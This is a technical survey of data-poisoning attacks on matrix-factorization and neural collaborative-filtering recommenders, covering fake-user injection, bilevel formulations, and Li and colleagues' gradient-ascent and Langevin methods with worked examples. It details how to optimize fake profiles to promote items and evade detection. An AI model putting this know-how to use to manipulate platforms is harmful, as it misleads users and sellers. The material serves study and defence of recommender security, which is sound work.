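# Poisoning matrix factorization and neural collaborative filtering with optimized fake users

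## Latent-factor recommenders and how fake users enter them

A recommender system picks a short list of items for each user from a catalog too large to browse, such as films, songs, restaurants or products. Many of these systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the recorded behavior of many others. Anyone who can open an account can add to that record. In a data poisoning attack, which older papers call shilling, someone registers fake accounts and has them rate items so that the system, once trained on those ratings, recommends what the attacker wants. Sellers have the clearest motive. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, cite a press report that one extra star in a product's rating brings its seller 5 to 9 percent more revenue.

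Early attacks generated fake ratings using simple rules. Researchers later optimized the ratings against a particular kind of recommender, most often matrix factorization and, more recently, neural collaborative filtering. Both represent each user and each item as a latent factor vector, a short list of numbers learned from the data.

### The rating matrix and matrix factorization

Collaborative filtering starts from a table with one row per user and one column per item, and almost all of its cells are empty. MovieLens-1M, a film dataset common in this research, has about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users, which fill less than 5 percent of the cells. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses Amazon Digital Music data, which are much sparser, with 88,639 ratings of 15,442 items by 8,844 users, or about ten ratings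 per user.

An entry's meaning depends on how the site collected it. Explicit feedback is a stated opinion, such as one to five stars. Implicit feedback records only that the user did something (bought, watched, clicked), so the entries are 1 or 0. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2017) points out that a 1 does not mean the user liked the item, and a 0 may mean only that the user has never come across it. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky) describes the same difficulty as a lack of evidence about what people dislike. With star ratings, an attacker has to choose which items each fake user rates and how many stars to give each one, but with implicit data the attacker chooses only the items.

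Matrix factorization fills in the blank cells. It gives user $u$ a vector $x_u$ and item $i$ a vector $y_i$, both of length $d$, and predicts the rating as their inner product:

$$\hat r_{ui} = x_u^\top y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_{uk}\, y_{ik}$$

Each of the $d$ positions is a factor. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) write in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* that some factors match recognizable qualities of a film, such as quirkiness or depth of character development, while others match nothing a person could name. A user's entry for a factor measures how much that user likes films that score high on it. Koren and colleagues took the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings, as proof that matrix factorization beats the older nearest-neighbor technique, which finds the users most similar to a given person and averages their ratings.

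Training finds the vectors by minimizing a squared error plus a penalty, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of observed ratings:

$$\min_{X,Y} \sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{E}} \left(r_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u \|x_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|y_i\|^2\right)$$

The penalty, or regularization, keeps the vectors small. Without it, if a user had rated ten items, the 64 adjustable numbers in that user's vector could match those ratings exactly and still give meaningless predictions for all other items.

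This loss is not convex in the users' and items' vectors together, but it becomes an ordinary least-squares problem as soon as one side stays fixed. Alternating minimization takes advantage of that. Hold all the user vectors still, and the best vector for item $i$ has a closed form, in which $\Omega^i$ is the set of users who rated the item and $I$ is the identity matrix:

$$y_i = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_{u\in\Omega^i} x_u x_u^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum_{u\in\Omega^i} r_{ui}\, x_u$$

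Alternating least squares fixes the user vectors and solves for the item vectors, then fixes the item vectors and solves for the user vectors, and repeats until the values converge. Stochastic gradient descent is the common alternative. It takes one observed rating at a time, computes the error $e = r_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i$, and takes a small step in the direction $e\,y_i - \lambda x_u$ for $x_u$ and $e\,x_u - \lambda y_i$ for $y_i$. With either method, the trained model predicts every missing rating and recommends to each user the $N$ unseen items with the highest predictions.

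The closed form for $y_i$ also shows how a fake account can affect real users who have no connection to it. With two factors and $\lambda = 1$, an obscure item whose only rating is 2 stars from a user with vector (2, 0) gets the vector (0.8, 0). The predicted rating for another real user, with vector (0, 2), is 0. If a fake user whose vector is also (0, 2) gives the item 5 stars, the item's vector becomes (0.8, 2) and the real user's predicted rating rises to 4. To get the vector (0, 2), the fake user has to rate other items the way people with that vector rate them, and choosing those ratings takes most of the skill in the attack.

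A fake rating has less effect on an item that already has many real ratings. If ten real users with the vector (0, 2) had already given the item 1 star each, the same fake rating would lift the prediction only from about 0.98 to 1.33. The example also keeps the user vectors fixed, whereas in real training they change too, as do the vectors of the other items the fake user rated.

### NeuMF, layer by layer

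Xiangnan He and colleagues thought the inner product was too rigid. In their small example, a new user's items overlap most with user 1's, then user 3's, then user 2's. Placing the new user closest to user 1 in a two-dimensional factor space always puts the new user closer to user 2 than to user 3, which is the wrong order. Adding factors would fix this but may overfit sparse data. They proposed instead to learn the function that combines the user and item vectors. Their general framework is called neural collaborative filtering, and its standard model is NeuMF (neural matrix factorization).

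NeuMF takes a user ID and an item ID as input, each encoded as a vector of zeros with a single 1. Multiplying this vector by a weight matrix selects one row of the matrix. That row is the embedding, the neural-network term for a latent factor vector. NeuMF has two branches that each train their own embeddings, so it keeps two embedding matrices for users and two for items.

The factorization branch multiplies its user vector and item vector position by position. In the original design, the products stay a vector so that the output layer can give each factor its own weight. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describe this step as an inner product, which would add the products into a single number.

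The other branch is a multilayer perceptron. It joins its user vector and item vector end to end and passes the result through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a bias and replaces negative values with zero. Each layer is also narrower than the one before; one configuration in the original paper has widths of 32, 16 and 8 over embeddings of length 16. When He and colleagues tried the branch with no hidden layers, it did no better than recommending the same popular items to everyone. Without those layers, the score is a weighted sum of the joined vectors, which is one number for the user plus one number for the item, so every user gets the same ranking.

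The output layer joins the ends of both branches, $\phi^{\text{GMF}}$ from factorization and $\phi^{\text{MLP}}$ from the perceptron, takes a weighted sum with weights $h$, and squeezes it to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$\hat s_{ui} = \sigma\!\left(h_1^\top \phi^{\text{GMF}}_{ui} + h_2^\top \phi^{\text{MLP}}_{ui}\right)$$

Drop the perceptron and the sigmoid, set every weight in $h_1$ to 1, and plain matrix factorization comes back.

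NeuMF trains on implicit feedback with the log loss of a binary classifier, which is $-\log \hat s_{ui}$ for a user-item pair that occurred and $-\log(1-\hat s_{ui})$ for one that did not. Because very few pairs occurred, He and colleagues drew a fresh random sample of those that did not at each iteration, four for every real interaction. They also found that training the two branches separately first and starting the joint model from the results usually helped, because gradient descent on this loss reaches only a local optimum, which depends on the starting point.

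A fake user has its own embeddings, which no real user shares, so in matrix factorization it can influence real users' recommendations only through the item vectors. In NeuMF it can also influence them through the shared layer weights. Items that the fake user doesn't interact with also enter NeuMF's training, as sampled zeros. NeuMF has no closed-form update like the one for $y_i$ above, so no formula directly gives the effect of a single fake rating, even with everything else held fixed.

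### Fake users, fillers and the hit ratio

A fake user is an account the attacker creates, whose ratings enter the training data. The target item is the one the attacker wants to promote. Each fake user gives it the top rating, or a 1 in implicit data, and also rates some filler items, which can be anything else in the catalog. Fillers make the account look ordinary and determine which real users it resembles. Researchers cap the number of fillers because most people rate few items, so an account with thousands of ratings stands out. Fang and colleagues used 20 fillers by default.

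Attack size is the number of fake users as a percentage of the number of real users. On the music data, an attack size of 0.5 percent means about 44 fake accounts, and 3 percent means about 265. Some papers, including *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), instead use the term for the number of fake users.

The usual measure of success is the hit ratio, HR@N: the fraction of real users whose top-$N$ list contains the target item. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of real users, $\Gamma_u$ the list that user $u$ receives, and $t$ the target,

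$$\text{HR@}N(t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbf{1}\{t\in\Gamma_u\}$$

This HR@10 counts only real users. Before any attack, Fang and colleagues measured an average of 0.0017 for random items on the music data, or about 15 of 8,844 users. The recommendation literature also uses the name HR@10 for a different measure, one of accuracy. When He and colleagues report 0.730 for NeuMF on MovieLens, they mean that the model ranked an item the user had chosen, held out from training, against 100 random others and placed it in the top 10 for 73 percent of users.

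The target's average predicted rating, another possible objective for an attacker, is a poor guide to how often the item will be seen. Lam and Riedl (2004) explained why in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*. Raising a prediction from 2 to 3 stars rarely gets an item seen, while raising it from 4 to 5 often does. Search logs from the MovieLens site showed that the median user stopped within the first 40 films of a recommendation list. In their experiments, one attack raised predictions by less than a tenth of a star on average but more than doubled how often the targets appeared in users' top 40.

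### Random, average and bandwagon attacks

Most later baselines derive from the attacks in that 2004 study. In the random attack, the fake user gives the target item the maximum rating and draws every other rating from a single normal distribution fitted to the whole dataset. For the MovieLens data, Lam and Riedl used a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1. In the average attack, the distribution for each item is centered on that item's mean rating, which many sites publish. Lam and Riedl's fake users rated every film, while those in later versions rate a limited number of filler items chosen at random.

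The bandwagon attack fills part of the profile with popular items. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues reasoned in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* that a few best-sellers appear in many users' histories, so a fake user who rates them has something in common with almost any user. Researchers define popularity differently. Burke and colleagues meant the most commonly rated items, while Cheng and colleagues describe the attack in terms of high average ratings. Huang and colleagues used the average rating for explicit data and frequency for implicit data. They drew a tenth of the filler items from the most popular tenth of the catalog and the rest from the remaining items.

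These recipes were developed against nearest-neighbor systems, which rely only on similarity. Burke and colleagues give an example with eight genuine users. The user most similar to Alice rated the attacker's book 0.0, so the system predicts that Alice will dislike it. If the attacker adds a fake profile that copies Alice's other ratings exactly and rates the book 1.0, that profile becomes her nearest neighbor and the prediction changes to 1.0.

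How much damage a recipe does depends on the type of recommender. Lam and Riedl added 100 average-attack users to 7,463 real ones, an attack size of about 1.3 percent, and tracked 22 target films. On a recommender that compares users with users, the number of targets in a typical top-40 list rose from 0.57 to about 11.5. On one that compares items with items, the same fake users raised it only from 0.24 to about 0.5. O'Mahony (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, reported successful attacks even when the attacker knew few of the domain's statistics.

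The gap between those two results is the main weakness of the approach. A recipe uses means, spreads and popularity counts to produce the same profiles whatever algorithm will train on them. It never checks whether the target item is moving up anyone's recommendation list. In a factor model, randomly chosen fillers reveal little about taste, so the attacker has little control over which real users the fake user will resemble. The fixed recipe also helps defenders. Tang and colleagues note that accounts made this way correlate strongly with one another and sometimes form their own clusters, which standard detection methods pick up.

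### The attacker's task as a bilevel problem

Optimized attacks begin by writing down what the attacker wants. Let $R$ be the real ratings and $\tilde R$ the ratings of $m$ fake users. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\tilde R}\ \text{HR@}N\big(t;\,\theta^*(\tilde R)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\tilde R) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, R \cup \tilde R)$$

subject to two limits. Each fake user rates the target and at most $n$ fillers, and every rating is a whole number from 0 to the maximum $r_{\max}$, with 0 standing for no rating. Here $\theta$ collects everything the recommender learns, and $\mathcal{L}$ is its ordinary training loss. The expression on the right is the site's own training run on the mixed data, in which it cannot tell real rows from fake ones. The expression on the left scores the outcome for real users. An optimization whose objective depends on the solution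 of another optimization is a bilevel problem.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) lets ratings take any value within a fixed range. To promote target items, it maximizes a weighted sum of their predicted ratings instead of a hit ratio. It also covers an attacker who only wants to ruin the predictions, and one who wants to promote an item while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Tang and colleagues restricted the fake data to zeros and ones. They also wrote that earlier work had not discussed the bilevel form explicitly, although Li and colleagues' objective, published four years earlier, has the same nested structure.

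Solving the problem exactly is infeasible. Whole-number ratings and a cap on fillers make it a search over combinations, and Fang and colleagues note that such integer programs are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. For implicit data, Tang and colleagues put the number of possible attacks at 2 raised to the product of the number of fake users and the number of items. On MovieLens-1M, there are roughly $10^{53}$ ways to choose 20 fillers for a single fake user.

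The usual alternative to a search of that size is to follow a gradient, but the hit ratio's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose the tenth item on a user's list has a predicted rating of 4.3. Raising the target item's predicted rating from 3.1 to 4.2 for that user leaves HR@10 unchanged, and raising it just past 4.3 makes HR@10 jump. An optimizer therefore can't use the gradient to tell that 4.2 is better than 3.1.

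Retraining takes the most computation, because the attacker has to train the recommender on each candidate set of fake ratings to score it. Huang and colleagues estimate that adjusting one fake user's ratings step by step could take thousands of iterations. At one training run per iteration, a thousand iterations for each of 60 fake users, equal to 1 percent of the users in MovieLens-1M, would take 60,000 runs. With NeuMF, the same attack can also give different hit ratios on identical data, because the loss has many local optima and two runs can end in different models.

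Published attacks therefore treat ratings as continuous until the end, replace the hit ratio with a smooth loss, and estimate how the trained model would respond to a change in the fake data without retraining it each time. They differ most in how they make that estimate and what they leave out of it.

### How much the attacker knows

The attacker needs a model to train, called the surrogate model, which is a copy of or stand-in for the recommender under attack, called the victim model. Most studies start with the case where the two match. For Fang and colleagues, full knowledge means that the attacker has all the ratings, knows that the site uses matrix factorization, and knows its settings, including the number of factors $d$ and the penalty $\lambda$. Cheng and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the victim's structure and parameters, gray-box when the attacker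 knows the algorithm but not its parameters, and black-box when the attacker knows neither.

Li and colleagues defend the strong assumption about the attacker's knowledge with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. A recommender has no key, so applying the rule means analyzing the worst case. They add that an attacker might learn the algorithm and even its settings from an insider, and that a site that relies on secrecy will underestimate what such an attacker can do. Burke and colleagues had earlier made the same argument against security through obscurity.

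The assumption about data has a more practical defense. Tang and colleagues observe that ratings and reviews on Amazon are public, as are follows on Twitter and upvotes on Quora. Huang and colleagues note that an attacker can write a crawler to collect such ratings. This argument is good for explicit ratings and other public actions, but weaker for the purchases, clicks and viewing histories that recommenders such as NeuMF often train on, because sites seldom publish those.

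It is harder to assume that an attacker knows the algorithm and its settings. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) write in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* that real attackers typically work in a black-box setting, where they can see little of the training data or the algorithm. Results that assume full knowledge are best read as estimates of what a well-informed attacker could do. They are not strict upper bounds, because every method for computing the fake ratings is approximate and a better one might do more harm with the same information.

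## Computing fake ratings from the optimality conditions of matrix factorization

Several later attacks on matrix factorization estimate the effect of fake ratings with a method that Li and colleagues worked out in 2016. Training ends at a point where no small change to the user and item vectors lowers the loss, so the vectors satisfy a known set of equations. Li and colleagues differentiate those equations to find how each item's vector moves when a fake rating changes. After one training run, the attacker can then compute the slope of their objective with respect to every fake rating. The technique had already been used against other kinds of model, and Li and colleagues credit Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, who used it in 2012 to poison support vector machines, a type of classifier.

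The attacker adds fake users, whose number is a fraction $\alpha$ of the number of real users. Each fake user rates at most $B$ items, and each rating can be any number between $-\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$. The scale is centered on zero, so a negative number is a bad rating.

### Availability, integrity and the light trace

Write $\bar r_{ui}$ for the prediction a recommender makes after training on the real ratings alone, and $\hat r_{ui}$ for its prediction after training on real and fake ratings together. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to make the system useless and maximizes the total squared change in its predictions for items that users have not rated:

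$$J^{\text{av}} = \sum_{(u,i)\notin\mathcal{E}} \left(\hat r_{ui} - \bar r_{ui}\right)^2$$

This measure, which Li and colleagues call the system's error, is the distance from the clean model's predictions, whether or not those predictions were right. A change that made the predictions more accurate would therefore also count as damage.

In an integrity attack, the attacker cares about a chosen set of items $\mathcal{T}$ and gives each one a weight $w_i$:

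$$J^{\text{in}} = \sum_{u} \sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} w_i\, \hat r_{ui}$$

A positive weight promotes the item. The sum covers all real users, including those who have already rated the item and would never see it recommended.

The hybrid attack uses a weighted sum of the two objectives, $J = \mu_1 J^{\text{av}} + \mu_2 J^{\text{in}}$. A negative $\mu_1$ penalizes changes to the predictions. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who uses this setting as leaving a "light trace". The target item rises while the other recommendations change little, so the site's operator is less likely to notice the attack.

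The penalty also applies to the target item's own predictions, which limits how far the attacker wants to raise them. In the experiments, the target has weight 2. With $\mu_1=-1$ and $\mu_2=1$, raising the target's prediction by $d$ for a user who has not rated it adds $2d-d^2$ to the objective. This gain is largest at $d=1$ and falls to zero at $d=2$, so this attacker would raise the prediction by only about one rating point even if fake accounts were free.

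### Projected gradient ascent

The basic algorithm is projected gradient ascent, or PGA. It begins by drawing $B$ items at random for each fake user and giving them random ratings. It then repeats four steps until the ratings stop changing:

1. Train the recommender on the real and fake ratings together.
2. Compute the gradient of $J$ with respect to every fake rating.
3. Move each fake rating a small step in the direction that raises $J$.
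4. Clip any rating above $\Lambda$ to $\Lambda$, and any rating below $-\Lambda$ to $-\Lambda$.

With step size $\eta$, steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$\tilde r_{vi} \leftarrow \text{clip}\!\left(\tilde r_{vi} + \eta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \tilde r_{vi}},\; -\Lambda,\; \Lambda\right)$$

where $\tilde r_{vi}$ is fake user $v$'s rating of item $i$. Drawing the items at random avoids the search over combinations of fillers. Once the items are settled, only the limits on each rating remain, and clipping enforces those exactly. The loop never swaps one item for another. A reviewer of the paper by Li and colleagues for the NIPS conference suspected that this shortcut could severely weaken the attack, and also pointed out that nothing in the analysis guarantees that the loop converges.

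The printed algorithm chooses $B$ random items for each fake user to rate, without ensuring that the target item is among them. Li and colleagues limited each fake user to 25 items in one experiment. With that limit and a catalog of 27,000 films, only about one fake user in a thousand would rate the target. The implementation presumably always includes it. Fang and colleagues, who later used PGA for comparison, describe it as giving the target high ratings and choosing the filler items at random.

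In *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques*, Hidano, Murakami and colleagues (2020) later adapted the attack to infer people's private ratings. They replaced the random draw with an optimization over the whole catalog. They capped the sum of each fake user's absolute ratings, which tends to push most ratings to zero, and then kept the items with the largest absolute ratings. They also estimated that the original algorithm's running time grows roughly as the number of users times the number of items times the number of factors. The MovieLens data that Li and colleagues used have 138,000 users and 27,000 films, or about 3.7 billion user-item pairs.

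### Differentiating the stationarity conditions

Computing the gradient is the difficult step because neither vector in a predicted rating $x_u^\top y_t$ has an explicit formula in terms of the fake ratings.

At the end of training, however, the slope of the loss is zero with respect to every vector. Let $z_v$ be the latent factor vector of fake user $v$, $\Omega_u$ and $\tilde\Omega_v$ the items that a real and a fake user rated, and $\Omega^i$ and $\tilde\Omega^i$ the real and fake users who rated item $i$. Setting the slopes to zero gives the stationarity conditions:

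$$\lambda x_u = \sum_{i\in\Omega_u} (r_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i)\, y_i$$

$$\lambda z_v = \sum_{i\in\tilde\Omega_v} (\tilde r_{vi} - z_v^\top y_i)\, y_i$$

$$\lambda y_i = \sum_{u\in\Omega^i} (r_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i)\, x_u + \sum_{v\in\tilde\Omega^i} (\tilde r_{vi} - z_v^\top y_i)\, z_v$$

These hold at any local minimum, so training does not have to find the best possible solution, though it does have to converge. (Li and colleagues allow different penalties for users and items. They also write the penalty in the loss as $2\lambda$, which strictly would put $2\lambda$ in these equations, but that only rescales $\lambda$.)

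The third condition contains $y_i$ on both sides. Since $(x^\top y)\,x = (x x^\top)\,y$, all the terms in $y_i$ can move to the left:

$$A_i\, y_i = \sum_{u\in\Omega^i} r_{ui}\, x_u + \sum_{v\in\tilde\Omega^i} \tilde r_{vi}\, z_v, \qquad A_i = \lambda I + \sum_{u\in\Omega^i} x_u x_u^\top + \sum_{v\in\tilde\Omega^i} z_v z_v^\top$$

This is the closed form from alternating least squares with the fake users added. Now hold every user vector fixed, real and fake, and change one fake rating $\tilde r_{vi}$. The matrix $A_i$ stays the same, and the right-hand side changes at the rate $z_v$, so

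$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \tilde r_{vi}} = A_i^{-1} z_v$$

The last factor in Li and colleagues' formula should be the fake user's vector, but they print the symbol for a real user's. Hidano and colleagues derive the formula line by line and get the fake user's vector as the last factor.

For an attacker who only wants to promote item $t$, the gradient for fake user $v$'s rating of the target is then

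$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \tilde r_{vt}} = w_t \Big(\sum_u x_u\Big)^{\!\top} A_t^{-1} z_v$$

Each new rater adds to $A_t$, so its inverse shrinks and a single fake rating changes the item's latent vector less. The gradient is negative if a fake user's tastes run opposite to those of real users on the whole. PGA then lowers that user's rating of the target to $-\Lambda$, because a low rating from someone with opposite tastes raises the target's predicted ratings for real users overall.

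With the user vectors fixed, the target's predicted ratings are a linear function of the fake ratings it receives, so PGA tends to push those fake ratings to the minimum or maximum allowed. Rounding them to whole stars afterward weakens the attack only slightly, even though the optimization treats ratings as continuous.

### An example with one latent factor

With a single factor and $\lambda=1$, all the vectors become plain numbers, and the item's factor is

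$$y = \frac{\sum (\text{rating}\times\text{user's factor})}{1+\sum (\text{user's factor})^2}$$

Suppose three honest users, each with factor 1, rate an item $-1$, 0 and 0. The numerator is $-1$ and the denominator is 4, so the item's factor is $-0.25$. The predicted rating for every honest user with factor 1 is also $-0.25$.

Now suppose two fake users, also with factor 1, each give the item a rating of 2. The numerator becomes $-1+2+2=3$ and the denominator $1+3+2=6$, so the item's factor rises to 0.5. The derivative formula gives the same result. If both fake users rated the item 0, its factor would be $-1/6$. The slope for each fake rating is $1/6$, so raising both ratings from 0 to 2 adds $4/6$.

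PGA would find these ratings quickly. If the three honest raters are the only real users and the target has weight 2, the gradient for each fake rating is $2\times3\times\tfrac16=1$. With a step size of 1, a rating that starts at 0.5 goes to 1.5 and then to 2.5, which the algorithm clips to 2.

As in the earlier two-factor example, an item's factor is harder to move when the item has many real ratings. If 300 honest users with factor 1 give it the same average rating of $-1/3$, its factor starts at $-100/301$, or about $-0.332$. The same two fake users raise it only to $-96/303$, or about $-0.317$. Raising it to 0.5 would take 167 fake users.

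The item's factor also depends on the fake users' own factor. In the example with three honest raters, if the fake users rate their fillers in a way that gives them factor 2, the numerator becomes $-1+4+4=7$ and the denominator $1+3+4+4=12$, so the item's factor rises to $7/12$, or about 0.583. If the fake users have factor 3, it falls back to 0.5. A user with factor 3 who rates an item 2 fits an item factor of $2/3$ exactly, so such users pull the item toward $2/3$ and no higher. An attacker who could tune the fillers would aim for the best user factor, which is about 1.7 in this case.

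### What fixed user vectors leave out

The formulas for PGA can't guide that search. Li and colleagues set the derivative of each real user's vector to zero because the real ratings do not change. However, the condition for $x_u$ also contains the vectors of the items that user $u$ rated, and those do change. Tang and colleagues later criticized the method for keeping only a partial derivative.

Differentiating the item condition without holding anything fixed shows what is missing. Write $e$ for the gap between a rating and its prediction, and $\partial$ for the derivative with respect to fake user $v$'s rating of some item $j$:

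$$A_i\,\partial y_i = \mathbf{1}\{i=j\}\, z_v + \sum_{u\in\Omega^i}\!\big[e_{ui}\,\partial x_u - (y_i^\top \partial x_u)\,x_u\big] + \sum_{v'\in\tilde\Omega^i}\!\big[e_{v'i}\,\partial z_{v'} - (y_i^\top \partial z_{v'})\,z_{v'}\big]$$

The approximation keeps only the first term on the right. The first sum it drops is the effect of real users' vectors shifting, which may well be small for a user with hundreds of genuine ratings, because those ratings keep the vector from moving much. The second sum is the effect of the fake users' vectors shifting. Dropping it causes more error, because a fake user has only the ratings that the attacker chose.

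The surviving term is zero unless $i=j$, so by these formulas a filler rating changes only that item's vector. When the attacker's only goal is promotion, the objective contains only the target's predictions, so filler ratings have zero gradient. PGA draws the filler items at random, gives them random ratings, and never changes those ratings. Li and colleagues do not state this, but it follows directly from their derivatives. They also give a formula for how a fake user's vector responds to its own ratings, $\partial z_v/\partial\tilde r_{vi} = (\lambda I + \sum_j y_j y_j^\top)^{-1} y_i$, where the sum runs over the items that user rated. The objective counts only real users' predictions, which are products of $x_u$ and $y_i$, so the chain rule as they apply it multiplies this derivative by zero.

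The one-factor example gives an idea of how much the approximation loses. Suppose each fake user gives the same rating $r$ to four fillers whose factors are all 0.5. With the fillers' factors held fixed and the target's rating left out of the sum, the fake user's own factor is $4\times0.5\,r/(1+4\times0.25)=r$. Raising the filler ratings from 1 to 2 therefore raises the fake users' factor from 1 to 2 and the target's from 0.5 to 0.583. At the starting point, a small increase in one fake user's four filler ratings raises the target's factor exactly as much as an equal increase in that user's rating of the target. The target's rating is already at its limit, so only the filler ratings can still improve the attack, but the approximation gives them all a slope of zero.

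Fillers do receive a gradient when the objective includes $J^{\text{av}}$, because $J^{\text{av}}$ covers predictions for every item. Each filler's gradient still passes only through that filler's own vector. Under the light-trace setting, PGA adjusts a filler rating to bring predictions for that filler back toward their clean values, which may help hide the attack but does not help it affect the target. Under a pure availability attack, PGA pushes predictions further in the direction they have already moved. The gradient would be zero if they had not moved, so this version needs random starting ratings.

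### Attacking nuclear-norm minimization

Li and colleagues also attack a second type of recommender, which fills in the whole table of predictions $X$ directly without choosing the number of factors beforehand. It minimizes

$$\sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{E}} (r_{ui} - X_{ui})^2 + 2\lambda\,\|X\|_*$$

The nuclear norm $\|X\|_*$ is the sum of the table's singular values. A singular value decomposition writes each prediction as $a_u^\top S\, b_i$, where $a_u$ and $b_i$ are vectors for the user and the item, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values $s_1, s_2, \dots$, which are the strengths of the factors. The penalty drives weak singular values to zero, so training determines how many factors remain. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum, which can happen in ordinary matrix factorization.

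The nuclear norm has corners, though, and an ordinary derivative does not exist at a corner. The absolute value function is the simplest case. At zero, any line with a slope between $-1$ and 1 touches its graph without crossing it. The set of all such slopes is called the subdifferential, and the nuclear norm has corners of this kind wherever a singular value is zero. Its stationarity condition requires the gaps between ratings and predictions to equal $\lambda$ times some member of the subdifferential. For each observed rating, this gives

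$$r_{ui} = a_u^\top (S+\lambda I)\, b_i + \lambda w_{ui}$$

The number $w_{ui}$ is an entry of a matrix $W$ that is orthogonal to all the factors in use and whose largest singular value is at most 1.

If the attacker holds $W$, $S$ and the item vectors fixed, each rating by a fake user is one linear equation in the entries of that user's vector. A user with fewer ratings than there are factors leaves many solutions possible, while a user with more may leave none. Li and colleagues therefore solve a ridge-regularized version, which minimizes the squared error in the equations plus a small penalty, set by $\tau$, on the size of the vector. It always has exactly one solution, and they can differentiate it. The same procedure for an item's vector gives

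$$\frac{\partial b_i}{\partial \tilde r_{vi}} \approx \Big(\sum_{u}(S+\lambda I)\,a_u a_u^\top (S+\lambda I) + \tau I\Big)^{-1}(S+\lambda I)\,a_v$$

with the sum running over everyone, real or fake, who rated the item. This is the earlier formula with $(S+\lambda I)\,a_u$ in place of each user's vector and $\tau$ in place of $\lambda$. Again, real users' vectors stay fixed.

Li and colleagues take the derivative of the singular value $s_k$ with respect to $\tilde r_{vi}$ to be $1/(a_{vk}\,b_{ik})$. Since $s_k$ enters every prediction, a filler rating receives a gradient even under pure promotion, unlike in the earlier attack. This formula for the derivative is crude, however, because it lets a single rating determine $s_k$, although the same $s_k$ appears in the equations for all the other observed ratings. It also grows without limit as $a_{vk}$ or $b_{ik}$ approaches zero, so the ratings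 with the least connection to a factor would appear to change its strength the most.

### Making fake users look ordinary with Langevin sampling

Some films are far more popular than others, so real people do not choose films uniformly at random. A defender who knows which films real users tend to rate can pick out PGA's fake users by their choices. Li and colleagues therefore developed a second algorithm that balances the attacker's objective against resemblance to real users.

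They first fit a normal distribution to the real ratings of each item $i$, with mean $\xi_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. In statistical terms, this is a prior, a description of what a user's ratings look like before the attack enters the picture. They then give each possible set of fake ratings a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\sum_{v,i}\frac{(\tilde r_{vi}-\xi_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \beta J\Big)$$

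and draw the fake ratings from this distribution. A small $\beta$ keeps them close to the prior, which makes the attack weaker but harder to detect. A large $\beta$ favors the attacker's objective. Because $J$ is a sum over users, the same value of $\beta$ gives the attack more weight on a larger site, so a value that works on one dataset does not carry over to another.

Drawing from this distribution exactly isn't feasible, since each evaluation of $J$ depends on a training run. They use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps and adds random noise to each one:

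$$\tilde r_{vi} \leftarrow \tilde r_{vi} + \frac{\eta}{2}\left(-\frac{\tilde r_{vi}-\xi_i}{\sigma_i^2} + \beta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \tilde r_{vi}}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\eta)$$

The first term in the brackets moves the rating toward the item's mean, and the second moves it in the direction that increases the attacker's objective $J$. The noise keeps the ratings from converging to the single most probable point, so over time they approximately follow the distribution. The gradient of $J$ is approximated in the same way as in PGA.

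During these steps each fake user has a rating for every item. At the end, the algorithm keeps only the $B$ items with the largest absolute ratings and clips those ratings to the allowed range. Popularity appears to influence the fake profiles through this selection. The printed formula for $\xi_i$ divides by the number of all users, not just those who rated the item. If blanks count as zero, a film that 1 percent of users rated, all at 1, has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. If half of all users rated it 1, both would be 0.5. The popular film is therefore much more likely to draw a large value and be kept.

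The cut also creates a mismatch, because the algorithm computes its gradients for fake users who have rated the whole catalog. After it deletes nearly all of those ratings, retraining will give the fake users different vectors.

Under a pure promotion objective, the gradient for the filler ratings is also zero here, at least for ordinary matrix factorization. Only the pull toward the mean and the noise affect these ratings, so they are draws from each item's fitted distribution. This is close to the average attack of 2004, except that this algorithm favors popular items as fillers and uses a separate spread for each item.

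### The MovieLens experiments

Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on a MovieLens dataset with 20 million ratings, using only people who had rated at least 20 films. They shifted the ratings to run from $-2$ to 2. The target was a random film with an average predicted rating of about 0.8, or 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. For comparison, they used a uniform attack, in which the fake users choose items and ratings at random.

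They first measured how much the attacks changed predictions overall, using the root mean square error (RMSE) between the clean and poisoned models' predictions on unrated items. PGA caused the largest error at most attack sizes, SGLD slightly less, and the uniform attack the least. When the attacker also tried to lower the target's rating ($\mu_1=1$, $\mu_2=-1$), the overall error was slightly smaller than when disruption was the only goal.

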